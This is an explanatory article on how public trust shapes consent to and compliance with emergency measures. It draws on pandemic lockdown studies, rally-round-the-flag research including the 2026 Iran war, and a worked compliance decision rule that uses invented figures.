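# Public trust and compliance with emergency measures against invisible or disputed threats

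## What does it mean for the public to consent to an emergency measure?

An emergency measure is a restriction or duty that a government imposes quickly, outside normal procedures or limits, to meet a danger it calls urgent. Examples include lockdowns, curfews, petrol rationing and sudden bans on a product. Most of these measures depend on large numbers of people cooperating, since no government has enough police to watch every home. Yet people often cannot perceive the danger themselves and know of it only because somebody has told them, and sometimes their leaders disagree about whether it exists. Researchers have studied whether people support such measures, obey them and keep obeying them, mostly in cases of pandemic, war and terrorism. Proposals for emergency limits on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same question, because few people can observe the dangers that such limits would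 address and experts dispute how large those dangers are.

### Consent, compliance and trust

Consent is the public's willingness to let a measure stand. It shows in opinion polls, votes and the absence of organised resistance. Compliance means doing what a measure requires, for whatever reason. In interviews for *Motivations and Limits for COVID-19 Policy Compliance in Germany and Switzerland*, some people said they had complied during the first wave to protect other people, while others had weighed the consequences or followed rules because they were rules. Political trust is the belief that a government or institution is competent, honest and acting in the public's interest.

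Compliance, consent and trust can each exist without the other two. Tyler and Mentovich's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) gives the example of a driver who puts down a phone because a patrol car has come into view. The driver complies, but need not agree with the law or think well of the people who passed it, and may pick the phone up again once the car has gone.

Trust without consent or compliance is less familiar. The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Trustworthy Government* (2022), points to Americans who protested against the Vietnam War although they believed their government generally served them fairly well and supported many of its programmes. Some acted from self-interest, but many were ready to sacrifice a great deal for their convictions. Those among them who refused to serve trusted the government but neither consented nor complied.

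People may consent to an emergency measure but be unable to afford to comply. A cleaner might distrust the ministers in charge, agree with a lockdown because a doctor in the family recommends it, and still go to work because the rent is due. Levi cites a British survey in which people less able to afford compliance were less likely to comply. She also cites a 2021 American survey in which 15 percent of respondents were unvaccinated but willing to be vaccinated, and 18 percent were unvaccinated and resistant. Some people held back because they feared losing work time, and so pay. Vaccination records alone don't distinguish between the willing and the resistant.

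### Four kinds of danger

How much a measure depends on trust varies with how people learn of the danger. People cannot see a virus, but some weeks into a serious outbreak many of them know somebody who has fallen ill, and they can compare that with what health officials tell them. This check is rough because illness lags behind infection, and a town with few cases can look safe just when a restriction would do the most good.

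Intelligence services hold the evidence of a terrorist plot and usually cannot publish it without exposing their sources, so the public gets only a warning or an alert level. There may be a trial later if the police stop the plot, but outsiders may never find out if the warning was a mistake.

Officials learn of a shortage from figures that the public may be unable to check. When the American government announced in 1942 that the country was running out of rubber, drivers could inspect their own tyres but not the national stock. Companies, journalists and opposition politicians can still challenge such figures if they have numbers of their own.

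Experts or leaders publicly dispute the existence or size of some dangers. With no single official account to accept or reject, people must decide whom to believe before deciding what to do. A danger can also change from one kind to another as it develops. People in most countries first heard of COVID-19 through reports from abroad, and then it filled their hospitals. In the United States it also became a partisan issue, with voters' beliefs and behavior differing by party.

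### Why people go along

Levi's answer comes from studying military service, a very hard case. *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1998 edition) argues that the benefits of a war could not possibly outweigh dying in one, yet people volunteer. She explains this through contingent consent, meaning that most citizens of democracies will usually agree to accept a burden if they think the government and other citizens are acting fairly. In *The Contingencies of Consent* (1997), she writes that people stop feeling obliged to obey when they believe that officials promote immoral policies, have ignored their interests or have betrayed them. Willing people also become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing. Levi described this as feeling like a "sucker" in an interview for the Berggruen Institute's *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

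Canada in the two world wars is one of her cases. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers and French speakers hardly at all. Many French speakers thought that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. They also worried about receiving orders in a language that some of them did not understand. The pattern fits the theory well, but the two communities differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of trust.

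Tom Tyler, a psychologist, came to a related view by studying ordinary laws. In a 1990 study that he summarises in *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), he compared three influences on obedience: people's estimate of the risk of getting caught, their belief that the authorities were entitled to obedience (legitimacy), and their own sense of right and wrong. Morality had the strongest influence, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of getting caught.

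Tyler argues that legitimacy comes largely from fair procedure. He interviewed people who had gone to traffic court in Chicago, where judges commonly dismissed minor cases on the assumption that turning up was punishment enough. These people went home with no fine or record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence. Tyler reports that people generally want a say in the decision, neutral and consistent treatment, respect, and honesty from authorities who have considered their needs.

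In an emergency, a government in a hurry tends to cut the hearings and consultations that people value. The evidence linking fair treatment to compliance is also disputed. People who think the police are fair do tend to say that they obey the law, but Nagin and Telep (2020) argue in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that researchers have not plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police is the cause. Law-abiding people may simply think better of the police.

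In *Why Trust Matters*, Marc Hetherington argues that American policy moved to the right after the 1960s because people lost faith in the federal government, which would have had to deliver most progressive policies. The public's own views had not moved to the right. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) explains that political scientists in this tradition treat trust as a rule of thumb for deciding whether to back government action. Trust should matter most when a policy asks people to give something up, or to go against their ideology, for something that will not benefit them directly, because they have to take it on faith that the sacrifice will do any good. A lockdown can require a similar sacrifice when a government asks healthy twenty-year-olds to stay at home largely for the sake of their grandparents.

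Experiments have not supported the causal part of this argument. *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton 2020) reports three survey experiments in which information about political corruption greatly increased trust but barely changed support for redistribution. Devine ran four more in Britain with nearly 7,000 respondents and found no effect, even when some respondents had to consider higher taxes, which is when trust ought to matter most. Devine also used a Swiss survey that followed about 12,600 people over 19 years, and found that when a person's trust rose or fell, their views on redistribution did not change with it. Trusting people were still more supportive than distrustful people throughout, which may be because some lasting trait influences both attitudes.

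These results give less reason to expect that raising trust slightly beforehand will win support for a sacrifice. It is less clear whether they apply to emergencies, because voters can form a view on taxes and pensions without first accepting an official's word that a hidden danger exists.

### A decision rule

A simple rule puts most of these influences on one scale. A person complies when

*believed risk × harm × share of harm averted + social pressure + expected penalty > cost*

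Believed risk is how likely the person thinks the harm is without the measure. Harm includes damage to other people, to the extent that the person cares about them. The share averted is the part of the harm that the person thinks compliance would prevent. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the believed risk is 5 percent, the harm is 300 and the share averted is one half. The expected benefit is then 7.5. Adding 4 for social pressure and nothing for penalties gives a total of 11.5, which exceeds the cost of 10, so the person complies. If distrust halves the believed risk, the total drops to 7.75 and the person does not comply. The tipping point is a believed risk of 4 percent, only a fifth below the original. The table adds three variations.

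| Invented case | Believed risk | Expected benefit | Social pressure | Expected penalty | Total | Cost | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the warning | 5% | 7.5 | 4 | 0 | 11.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Distrust halves the believed risk | 2.5% | 3.75 | 4 | 0 | 7.75 | 10 | No |
| Same distrust, plus a fine of 50 and a 1-in-20 chance of getting caught | 2.5% | 3.75 | 4 | 2.5 | 10.25 | 10 | Yes |
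| Believes the warning, but neighbours ignore the measure | 5% | 7.5 | 2 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | No |
| Believes the warning, but cannot work from home | 5% | 7.5 | 4 | 0 | 11.5 | 15 | No |

Compliance depends more on trust when a threat is invisible. Suppose that people average the official estimate of the risk with their own, and that their trust is the weight they give the official one. Officials put the risk at 5 percent. If the threat is invisible and a person's own estimate is zero, someone who gives officials half the weight ends up at 2.5 percent, which is the case of non-compliance above. If the same person has instead seen enough sick neighbours to guess 4 percent unaided, the average is 4.5 percent, the total is 10.75, and the person complies without trusting officials any more than before. Experience can also reduce compliance, if what people see around them is reassuring and wrong.

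A person who doubts that officials know what they are doing may also doubt that the measure works. If the share they expect it to avert falls by half along with the believed risk, the total is below 6.

The rule fits some dangers badly. One driver who saves a set of tyres makes no measurable difference to a national rubber supply, so the share of harm averted is close to zero, and so is the first part of the sum. That leaves social pressure, penalties and something like Levi's willingness to contribute as long as others do. Adding the terms also assumes that they are independent. Tyler and Mentovich cite research in which the threat of punishment weakened people's own reasons for obeying, so a fine counted as 2.5 may add less than that. But Levi notes American evidence that a mandate can raise vaccination among people who were hesitant rather than resistant.

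*The People versus Behavioral Science* (Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and van Rooij, 2026) reports a survey that asked 3,326 Dutch adults in May 2021 how consistently they kept their distance from others, and measured a range of possible reasons. Compliance correlated with thinking the measure effective and proportionate (.58), seeing the virus as a threat (.51) and seeing other people comply (.43), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It had almost no correlation with the likelihood of punishment (.06) or the costs of the measures (−.06).

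So belief and social pressure correlated well with compliance, while penalty and cost hardly did. Neither weak result is conclusive. Respondents on average thought punishment unlikely, so the result doesn't show what effect a credible fine would have had. The cost questions were about the likely harm from coronavirus measures in general, and a waiter whose restaurant has closed bears that harm whether or not he keeps his distance in the supermarket. Compliance correlated most strongly, at .66, with being practically able to keep a distance, which is arguably a better measure of cost. Moral agreement with the measure came next at .61. The rule has no term for moral agreement, but people who felt threatened also tended to think distancing was right, and correlations alone cannot separate the two.

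### How researchers measure consent and compliance

Pollsters ask people whether they support a measure and how far they trust the government. Levi has long been wary of the trust question, because the answer may reflect feelings about the politicians in office or irritation with the tax authorities, and she prefers to study what people do. Behaviour also needs interpreting, since refusal can be a protest or laziness. More careful questionnaires help a little. *Social distancing in America*, for instance, measured a normative obligation to obey the authorities (roughly, thinking one ought to obey) separately from a non-normative one (feeling that one has no choice).

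When pollsters ask people about their conduct, they may describe it as better than it was. Some also have nothing to report. In the Dutch survey, 60 percent of the answers about public transport were missing, mostly because respondents said the question did not apply to them, and the researchers had to estimate the missing answers from the rest.

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, show whether a change in one attitude goes with a change in another. The Swiss data showed this for trust and views on redistribution, where a single poll would have shown only that the two were correlated. But panels lose members over time, and those who stay may be more cooperative than those who leave.

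Phone-location data cover very large numbers of people and do not rely on anyone's memory or honesty. But they record only movement, so a person who stays at home out of conviction looks the same as one whose workplace has shut. People who have no phone, or who leave it behind, are not counted. Observers can also count how many passers-by wear masks in a street. This captures real behaviour, but only in that street at that hour, and the same people may take their masks off at a crowded family dinner.

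## Does a crisis make people support the government that acts?

The rally effect, or rallying round the flag, is a sudden rise in support for leaders or institutions at the start of a crisis. The political scientist John Mueller described it in 1970, using the approval ratings of American presidents. He expected it after events that were international, involved the president directly and were "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused", a phrase quoted in Hegewald and Schraff's *Who rallies around the flag?* (2022). The event did not have to be a success for the government. President Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, according to Ramsay and Gallagher's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026).

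The most famous rally followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ramsay and Gallagher report that George W. Bush's approval rose by 39 points, from 51 to 90 percent, which implies that about four in five of the people who had not approved of him changed their answer. Kritzinger, Foucault and colleagues (2021), in *'Rally round the flag'*, put the rise at 35 points, probably because their end point is an earlier poll, and report that it took more than a year to fade. Trust in government, a different measure, fell back sooner, and among young adults it had returned to its old level about six months after the attacks.

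Other rallies have been much smaller. Kritzinger and colleagues put them at 10 to 20 points, lasting a few weeks or months. That range may be too high, because researchers tend to write about the crises that moved the polls. Hegewald and Schraff cite earlier work in which crises other than wars often produced no rally. A pandemic was therefore not an obvious candidate for a rally, since it has no foreign enemy and no single start date.

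### Patriotism, fear or a silent opposition

One explanation is that when outsiders threaten a country, its people rally around national symbols, including the leader. A related explanation is that fear, rather than patriotism, increases support, because people who feel in danger want protection and so think better of whoever has the power to provide it. The particular emotion seems to matter. Hegewald and Schraff cite Swiss research in which fear was associated with higher trust during the pandemic and anger with lower trust. Lehrer, Bahnsen and colleagues (2025), in *Rallying around the leader in times of crises*, report opposing effects for perceived threat and anxiety, which most writers on the subject treat as much the same.

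Richard Brody, another political scientist, explained the rally instead by what the public hears. In the first days of a crisis, the president and a few officials have nearly all the information. Opposition leaders have little to base an attack on and may look disloyal if they try, so they keep quiet or offer their support. Journalists then have no criticism to report. On this account, people respond to unusually favourable news when they answer pollsters, even if they feel no more patriotic or frightened than before, and the rally ends when the criticism resumes.

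The two accounts lead to different predictions when leaders dispute the danger. If fear drives the rally, anyone who believes in the danger should rally, regardless of party, and a dispute weakens the rally only by persuading some people that they have nothing to fear. If Brody is right, a public dispute should prevent a rally among the disputing leaders' followers, even those who are frightened. Whether frightened opposition supporters rally when their leaders dispute the danger would therefore help show which account is right.

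### What happened when Europe locked down

In March 2020, governments across Western Europe ordered people to stay at home while several surveys were already running. Bol, Giani and colleagues had commissioned one of them, an online survey of about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries between 2 March and 3 April, which they report in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (2020). Seven of those countries began a national lockdown during that period. The survey company sent its invitations in batches, so whether someone answered before or after the lockdown was nearly random. The two groups were similar in age, education and political leaning.

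Those who answered afterwards were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. Their trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3 percent of the full scale. These changes are small compared with the American rallies, although voting intention is harder to shift than approval. School and workplace closures had no such effect.

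Bol and colleagues then asked whether people were responding to the lockdown or to the virus. They reasoned that if it was the virus, support should have risen as days passed or as deaths increased, whether or not a lockdown was in force. They found no reliable sign of either, and concluded that citizens had understood that lockdowns were necessary and had rewarded the governments that imposed them. They called this retrospective evaluation of performance, which is a slightly odd term for a period of days. Because illness lags behind infection, nobody could yet have seen any results, so respondents could at most have rewarded the decision to lock down.

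*Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Schraff, 2020) challenged this finding, using a representative survey of Dutch households from the same month. Trust was already rising before the Dutch lockdown, and when Schraff modelled that rise as a curve, the lockdown effect disappeared. The number of infections did have a robust effect on trust. People's views of the economy, which normally predict their trust in politicians well, became less predictive as the virus spread. Schraff took this to mean that collective fear had overridden people's usual judgements of the government.

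The dispute is about the shape of the trend in trust. Suppose that trust starts just above 50 on a 100-point scale, and that the excess over 50 doubles every day, as cases do: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8. A lockdown begins on the fifth day and has no effect. Average trust is about 5 points higher after the lockdown than before it. Allowing for a straight-line trend removes just over half of that difference, leaving an apparent lockdown effect of 2.4 points. To find the true effect of zero, a researcher has to allow for a curved trend.

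Bol and colleagues controlled for time with a simple count of days, which leaves them open to this objection. But they also controlled for deaths, which followed their own rising curve, and reran the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen lockdown dates. The false dates almost never produced an effect, though a steadily accelerating trend should have made some of them look like turning points. The Dutch evidence is also mixed. *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* (Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues, 2021) used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that experienced the event. It found that the lockdown raised trust, and raised it more among people at higher risk of serious illness. Those people had the most to gain from the lockdown but also the most to fear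 from the virus, so either could explain their larger increase in trust.

A survey of unemployed blue-collar workers in Denmark had been running for two days when the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a lockdown on the evening of 11 March. Trust in her administration averaged only 4.16 out of 10 among the 852 people who had already answered, and 5.57 among the 1,273 who answered between then and the end of the month. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* cites this result as evidence that even the people most vulnerable to the economic shock rallied behind the government, and mentions a similar rise in New Zealand during the first 18 days of its lockdown.

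No Dane had yet died of COVID-19, so deaths at home cannot explain the rise in trust. But trust also rose in the courts, which had taken no part in the decision, so people may not have been responding only to good performance. The rise is also hard to tie closely to the announcement. When the comparison covers only the week on either side of it, the rise in trust in the administration shrinks to about three quarters of a point and is hard to tell from chance. The government also relaxed the rules for unemployment benefit on 12 March, which these respondents had reason to welcome, but the effect remained after allowing for that.

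### The measure or the danger?

The best evidence that danger itself raises support for a government comes from people whose own governments had not yet acted. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March 2020 while a survey was under way in France, Germany, Poland and Spain. In *Crisis signaling*, De Vries, Bakker and colleagues (2021) found that respondents interviewed after the announcement were 4.4 percentage points more likely to feel close to a party in their own government. The result held when they excluded people interviewed after their own country had locked down. They found little sign that people had been checking how well prepared their governments were. Internet searches for "lockdown" surged in all four countries, but searches for "intensive care unit" did not, and better-educated respondents reacted no differently from the rest.

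The design is limited because only 488 of the 5,303 respondents answered after the Italian announcement, and support for prime ministers' parties had begun to rise a few days earlier. That early rise makes 9 March less of a turning point, but it doesn't support the idea that people were rewarding a domestic lockdown. De Vries and colleagues also note that leaders became more popular however they responded. Boris Johnson in Britain and Stefan Löfven in Sweden gained support even though both played down the danger at first. Donald Trump, whom critics attacked for responding slowly, reached 49 percent approval, then the highest of his presidency.

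If fear raises trust in government, news that the danger is easing should lower it. Trust fell in both the United States and Britain after Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their vaccine worked, before either government had had time to act on the news. The American evidence is less clear, because broadcasters had called the presidential election for Joe Biden only two days earlier.

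To tell whether the measure or the danger raises trust, researchers would need to compare places that face similar danger but differ in whether they impose the measure. For example, they could survey the same people before and after a lockdown in two neighbouring districts with similar numbers of infections, only one of which locks down. If trust rose only in the locked-down district, the lockdown would be responsible, whereas an equal rise in both would be due to the danger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people in the open district would hear about the lockdown next door, just as the French heard about Italy's.

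Many people probably first grasped how serious the virus was when they learned that a government somewhere had locked down a whole country. On the present evidence, alarm seems to have started the rise in support for governments, and lockdowns may have added to that support partly by spreading the alarm. If governments earn support simply by acting, they can impose restrictions before an invisible danger has caused any apparent harm and expect credit for it. But if support depends on fear, the public must already be frightened, or the restrictions themselves must frighten them.

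### Frightened people who did not rally

Fear alone did little to raise trust in the French government in the first months of Covid-19. Kritzinger and colleagues used panel surveys from Austria and France that ran from March to July 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the Austrian government was just below 0.5 in January and 0.7 in late March, then declined steadily until the summer. In France it began at about 0.3 and moved little. The January figures come from separate surveys, so only the later changes follow the same individuals. Yet the French rated the threat to health above 0.8 throughout March and April, higher than the Austrians did. They had good reason to worry, as French hospitals were sending patients abroad.

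In Austria, people who thought the health threat very severe trusted the government whichever party they had voted for. In France, seeing a severe threat went with much higher trust among government supporters but lower trust among opposition supporters. Every party in the Austrian parliament had backed the lockdown, whereas left-wing members of the French parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained. Fear produced a rally only where opposition politicians backed the measures, which is roughly what Brody's account predicts.

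A comparison of two countries cannot prove this, though. As many as 60 percent of French people thought their government was doing too little, and a frightened person who thinks so has a reason for distrust unrelated to party politics. The Austrian coalition had also been in office for barely two months when the lockdown began, while the French government had been in office since 2017 and had had more time to disappoint people.

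Kritzinger and colleagues suggest that France's low initial trust also played a part, but Dutch evidence makes this less convincing as a general rule. Hegewald and Schraff followed 1,832 people from before the pandemic into its first wave and found the strongest rally among those who had trusted politicians least, such as people on low incomes and supporters of populist parties. Trust also rose sharply among older people but not at all among the young, for whom the virus was less dangerous and the restrictions arguably more of a burden. An average rise in support can therefore hide a large group whose support has not changed, and in this case governments were asking that group to give up a good deal.

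### No rally for the war on Iran

Mueller developed the idea for wars and international crises, so a war with no rally is a more serious exception than a pandemic with none. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. Ramsay and Gallagher report that Trump's average approval was 41 percent just before the attack and 39 percent on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. Morning Consult found no immediate change (quoted in Political Wire, *Poll Finds No Rally Effect After Iran Strikes*, 2026). In a late-March Reuters/Ipsos poll, approval had fallen from 40 to 36 percent within days as fuel prices rose (L'Orient Today, *Trump's approval hits new 36 percent low as fuel prices surge*, 2026). By late August, it was 32 percent in a UMass Amherst poll (2026).

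George H. W. Bush's approval, by contrast, rose during the Gulf War of 1991. RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026) gives it as 64 percent a few days before the American attack on Iraqi forces, 82 percent a few days after the attack began, and 89 percent after the ceasefire.

Trump's approval was already falling in 2026 for other reasons, including new tariffs and the use of lethal force against people protesting over immigration enforcement, so a small rally might have gone unnoticed. Ramsay and Gallagher therefore also looked at polls about the war itself. Support for the war peaked at between 45 and 50 percent in the opening days and then fell, reaching 31 percent in a YouGov poll on 20 April. No action or explanation from the administration raised it.

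In a Fox News poll from the first days of the war, 61 percent of respondents agreed that Iran posed a real threat to national security. But in a Quinnipiac poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 55 percent did not think the threat was imminent, against 39 percent who did, and 62 percent said the president had not clearly explained the reasons for the attack. Tim Malloy, a polling analyst at Quinnipiac, connected the absence of a rally in support with the fact that people did not perceive an imminent threat like the one in 2001. The administration gave the need to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons as one reason for the war, but it had made that case harder by announcing the previous summer that American bombs had "obliterated" the Iranian nuclear programme. People can evidently accept that a danger is real without accepting that it is an emergency, and a government that wants to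 skip the normal procedures has to persuade them of both.

The war gives mixed support to Brody's account. Democratic politicians spoke up, but cautiously, in Ramsay and Gallagher's reading. They insisted that Congress should approve further military action, a popular demand, and avoided saying how they would deal with Iran themselves. Democratic voters did not wait for stronger criticism before opposing the war. Majorities against it formed almost at once, and by late April 89 percent of Democrats opposed it, along with 66 percent of independents and 20 percent of Republicans. Perhaps Democrats had heard so much criticism of Trump over the previous decade that they didn't need to hear more.

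This suggests that political polarisation may have weakened rallies in general. A president's own supporters already approve of him, so a large rally has to come from everyone else, and in a polarised country those people start out hostile. Trump needed to win over only about 15 percent of those who did not already approve of him to reach 50 percent approval, a far smaller share than Bush won over in 2001, but he did not manage it. Kritzinger and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the French case, that a rally requires a degree of agreement in society that very high polarisation can destroy.

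The American comparison, however, rests on a handful of events that differ in much more than polarisation. The September 11 attacks killed thousands of people in the United States. The 1991 war was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Bush had five months to argue for it. The attack on Iran surprised the public, which the administration had done nothing to prepare, so it might not have produced a rally in a less divided country either. Rallies can also occur despite hostility between parties. In Spain, trust in political institutions rose after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, even though the government and its opponents were quarrelling bitterly over who had planted the bombs.

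## Do people who trust the government comply more and accept more limits on their freedom?

Trust in government rose across much of Europe in March 2020. Higher trust helps control a danger only if people who trust the government behave differently from people who don't. During the pandemic, people who trusted the government did follow the rules more closely on average, but the difference was modest, and in some circumstances trust seems to have made people less careful.

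### Phone records from 233 regions

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, compared how much people in 233 regions of 19 European countries cut their movements when lockdowns began. They measured each region's trust in politicians with a 2016 survey, so the answers could not reflect how the government had handled the virus. They measured movement with records that Google compiles from its users' phones.

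Until early March, visits to shops, restaurants and other places of recreation changed in nearly the same way in high-trust and low-trust regions. After mid-March they dropped by about 35 points on a 100-point scale, and the drop was about 5 points, or 14 to 16 percent, larger in high-trust regions. Commuting and public transport use showed a similar gap. Trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed, showed no gap, so the differences were probably not an artifact of the phone data.

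The design removes permanent differences between regions, but not differences in how easily people could stay at home once the government asked them to. If high-trust regions have more office workers, their commuting would fall further even if everyone were equally willing to comply. Bargain and Aminjonov allowed for unemployment and population density but not for the kinds of jobs people did, though this matters less for leisure trips. They also had only national figures for deaths, so fear of a bad local outbreak could be mistaken for obedience. When they used local internet searches about COVID deaths as a proxy for local worry, the results barely changed.

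### The average of many surveys

Most researchers asked people how much they trusted the government and how well they followed the rules. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 426 estimates from 67 studies and found an average correlation of 0.11 between political trust and compliance. In a group of 200 people, if trust and compliance were unrelated, 50 of the 100 most trusting people would be among the 100 most compliant. A correlation of 0.11 raises that number to roughly 53 or 54.

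The correlation was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe and close to zero elsewhere, though researchers had done fewer studies in other regions and Devine and colleagues found none from Africa. It also depended on whom people trusted. Compliance was more strongly correlated with trust in the government (0.12) than with trust in public health authorities (0.06, which could be due to chance). For vaccination, the correlation was stronger with trust in health authorities (0.18) than in the government (0.07). People may look to the government when deciding whether to obey a rule, but to medical officials when judging whether a vaccine is safe.

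Trust in a particular leader did not reliably predict compliance, partly because some leaders did not support the measures. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* reports that trust in national and local institutions predicted both mask wearing and distancing, while trust in national political leaders predicted neither. Pollsters often measure a rally by a leader's approval rating, so a large rally is weak evidence that people will do what the government asks.

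Nearly all of these studies rely on self-reported behaviour, and most cannot show that trust came before compliance. Cooperative people may be more inclined both to trust governments and to follow rules. A survey of 23,733 people in 23 countries, *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, gives some reason to suspect this. Trust was associated with protective behaviour such as handwashing and avoiding crowds (0.17), but slightly more strongly with behaviour meant to help other people (0.23).

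Panel surveys avoid part of this problem because they follow the same people over time. *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2021) analysed weekly answers from 51,600 British adults between April and June 2020, comparing each person with their own average. When someone's confidence in the government rose, that person tended to report slightly better compliance afterwards. Changes in loneliness or mental health had little such effect, even though several factors in the study correlated strongly with compliance across different people. A good part of the usual correlation therefore probably comes from lasting differences between people.

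The participants were volunteers, and those who complied less also answered fewer of the surveys. Still, the study is stronger evidence than a single poll would be that confidence itself affects compliance. Its result differs from that of the Swiss panel on redistribution, possibly because trust matters more in an emergency, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### From trust to infections

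*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for conditions such as season, altitude and national income. Countries where people had more trust in the government and in each other had fewer infections. Experts' ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections. If the associations with trust are causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 12.9 percent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 percent.

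These figures are striking, but they are weak evidence about compliance. Bollyky and colleagues examined how trust might affect infections. When they compared richer countries with better access to vaccines, they found that the more trusting ones had vaccinated more of their people. For movement, they report a link only with corruption, and people in less corrupt countries reduced their movement more. The researchers measured each country's largest fall in movement at any time, which may depend more on how strict its lockdown was than on how willingly people obeyed.

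Cause and effect could also run the other way. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents had already seen how well their government was coping. The infection rates are estimates from a model, and where countries had no data on trust in government, the researchers estimated it statistically. They describe the work as exploratory and not designed to identify causes.

The larger figure for trust in other people fits Levi's idea that people accept a burden more readily when they expect others to do their share. But trust in other people can also make going out seem safe. *Coronagraben in Switzerland* reports that movement during the national lockdown fell by 7 percentage points less in cantons where people were more trusting of others. It suggests that people there expected strangers to keep their distance and wash their hands, so they saw less need to stay at home.

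### Singapore's careful government and relaxed public

Trust in government may have a similar effect. In *The paradox of trust, perceived risk and public compliance* (2023, first published in 2020), Catherine Wong and Olivia Jensen used social media and online focus groups to study Singapore between January and April 2020. The government was competent and open, and it emphasised how bad things could get, an approach they call defensive pessimism. Yet people continued to see little risk, and many did not follow the advice. Wong and Jensen argue that people who believe the authorities have a danger under control may see less need to act themselves.

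*What can we learn about our risk behaviour* (2020), from IPUR at the National University of Singapore, describes some participants who thought they were managing the risk by meeting only a few close friends. When someone pointed out that one of those friends might be infected, they said they were willing to take that risk. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs blog, participants even gave the government's openness as a reason for feeling safe. On 7 April the government replaced much of its advice with a partial lockdown, which closed most workplaces and lasted about eight weeks.

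The focus groups show that some people reasoned this way, but they do not show that trusting Singaporeans complied less than distrustful ones. Before the lockdown, the government had limited gatherings to fewer than ten people, so some of the behaviour, such as dinner with friends, may have been within the rules.

*Government trust, perceptions of COVID-19 and behaviour change* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2020) did make the comparison, using seven surveys of up to 633 Singaporeans over the same months. Compared with other people, those who trusted the government's communications had about 0.6 times the odds of thinking they were likely to catch the virus, and of expecting to die if they caught it. This is the complacency Wong and Jensen described. But people who trusted the communications also had 2.2 times the odds of seeing the virus as a threat, and they were more likely to take precautions.

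So trust may have reassured people about their own risk while convincing them that the country had a serious problem. In Lim's sample, the second effect seems to have influenced behaviour more. This comparison is uncertain, however, because more than nine in ten participants in every survey said they could trust the government to tell them the facts, which left few distrustful people to compare with the rest.

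### When trust makes people less careful

Whether trust encourages caution probably depends on what people are trusting an institution to do. Chan, Brumpton and colleagues (2020), in *How confidence in health care systems affects mobility and compliance*, used Google's records of time spent at home in 38 European countries, broken down by region for most of them. Where people had little confidence in the health system, they started staying at home sooner, but their response also levelled off sooner and then weakened more. Regions with high confidence responded more strongly once the government ordered people to stay at home except for essential trips.

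People who doubt that their local hospital could cope have good reason to avoid infection without waiting for an order, while those who expect excellent treatment can take more risk but may also be more willing to do as the authorities say. These two motives for caution can also work together. Movement fell sharply in regions where trust in government was high but confidence in health care was low. People there presumably believed the warnings but did not expect a hospital to save them.

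Trust therefore affects several terms in the earlier decision rule at once. It raises the believed risk if officials are giving a warning, but lowers the expected harm if people count on good care. It may also lower the share of harm that people think they can avert themselves, if they expect the government to deal with the danger. The invented person who believes the warning has a total of 11.5, which exceeds the cost of 10. If confidence in hospitals lowers the harm from 300 to 200, the total falls to 9 and the person goes out. If the government then turns its advice into an order, and friends who didn't mind before start to disapprove, so that social pressure rises to 6, the total becomes 11. The person then stays in, despite being no more frightened than before.

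Trust should therefore do the most harm when a government gives vague advice, leaves people to judge the risk for themselves, and seems to have everything under control. It should help most when the government asks for specific actions and explains that it cannot succeed without the public's help.

Bargain and Aminjonov checked whether people in distrustful regions had isolated themselves more than people in trusting ones while official measures were still weak, perhaps because they expected the government to handle its response badly. They found no sign of this. But they had measured trust in politicians, and people who have no confidence in politicians may still rely on hospitals.

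A Chinese study, *Risk-driven or authority-based*, found that trust in the government and in experts weakened the connection between perceived risk and compliance, and treats this as another paradox of trust. But a weaker connection doesn't have to mean less compliance. Suppose 40 percent of distrustful people comply when they see little risk and 80 percent when they see a lot, while among trusting people the figures are 75 and 85 percent. Perceived risk makes much less difference to the trusting group, yet more of them comply in both cases. That would be an advantage against an invisible threat, because the government would not have to frighten people first.

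### Careful without an order, and unable to obey one

Some of the caution visible in phone records from 2020 was clearly voluntary. People in Chan's low-confidence regions reacted early and responded less to orders when they came. In Bargain and Aminjonov's data, the gap between high-trust and low-trust regions was already detectable in the second week of March, slightly before the average lockdown date. Some of what they call compliance may therefore have been trusting people acting on warnings or advice before the law required them to.

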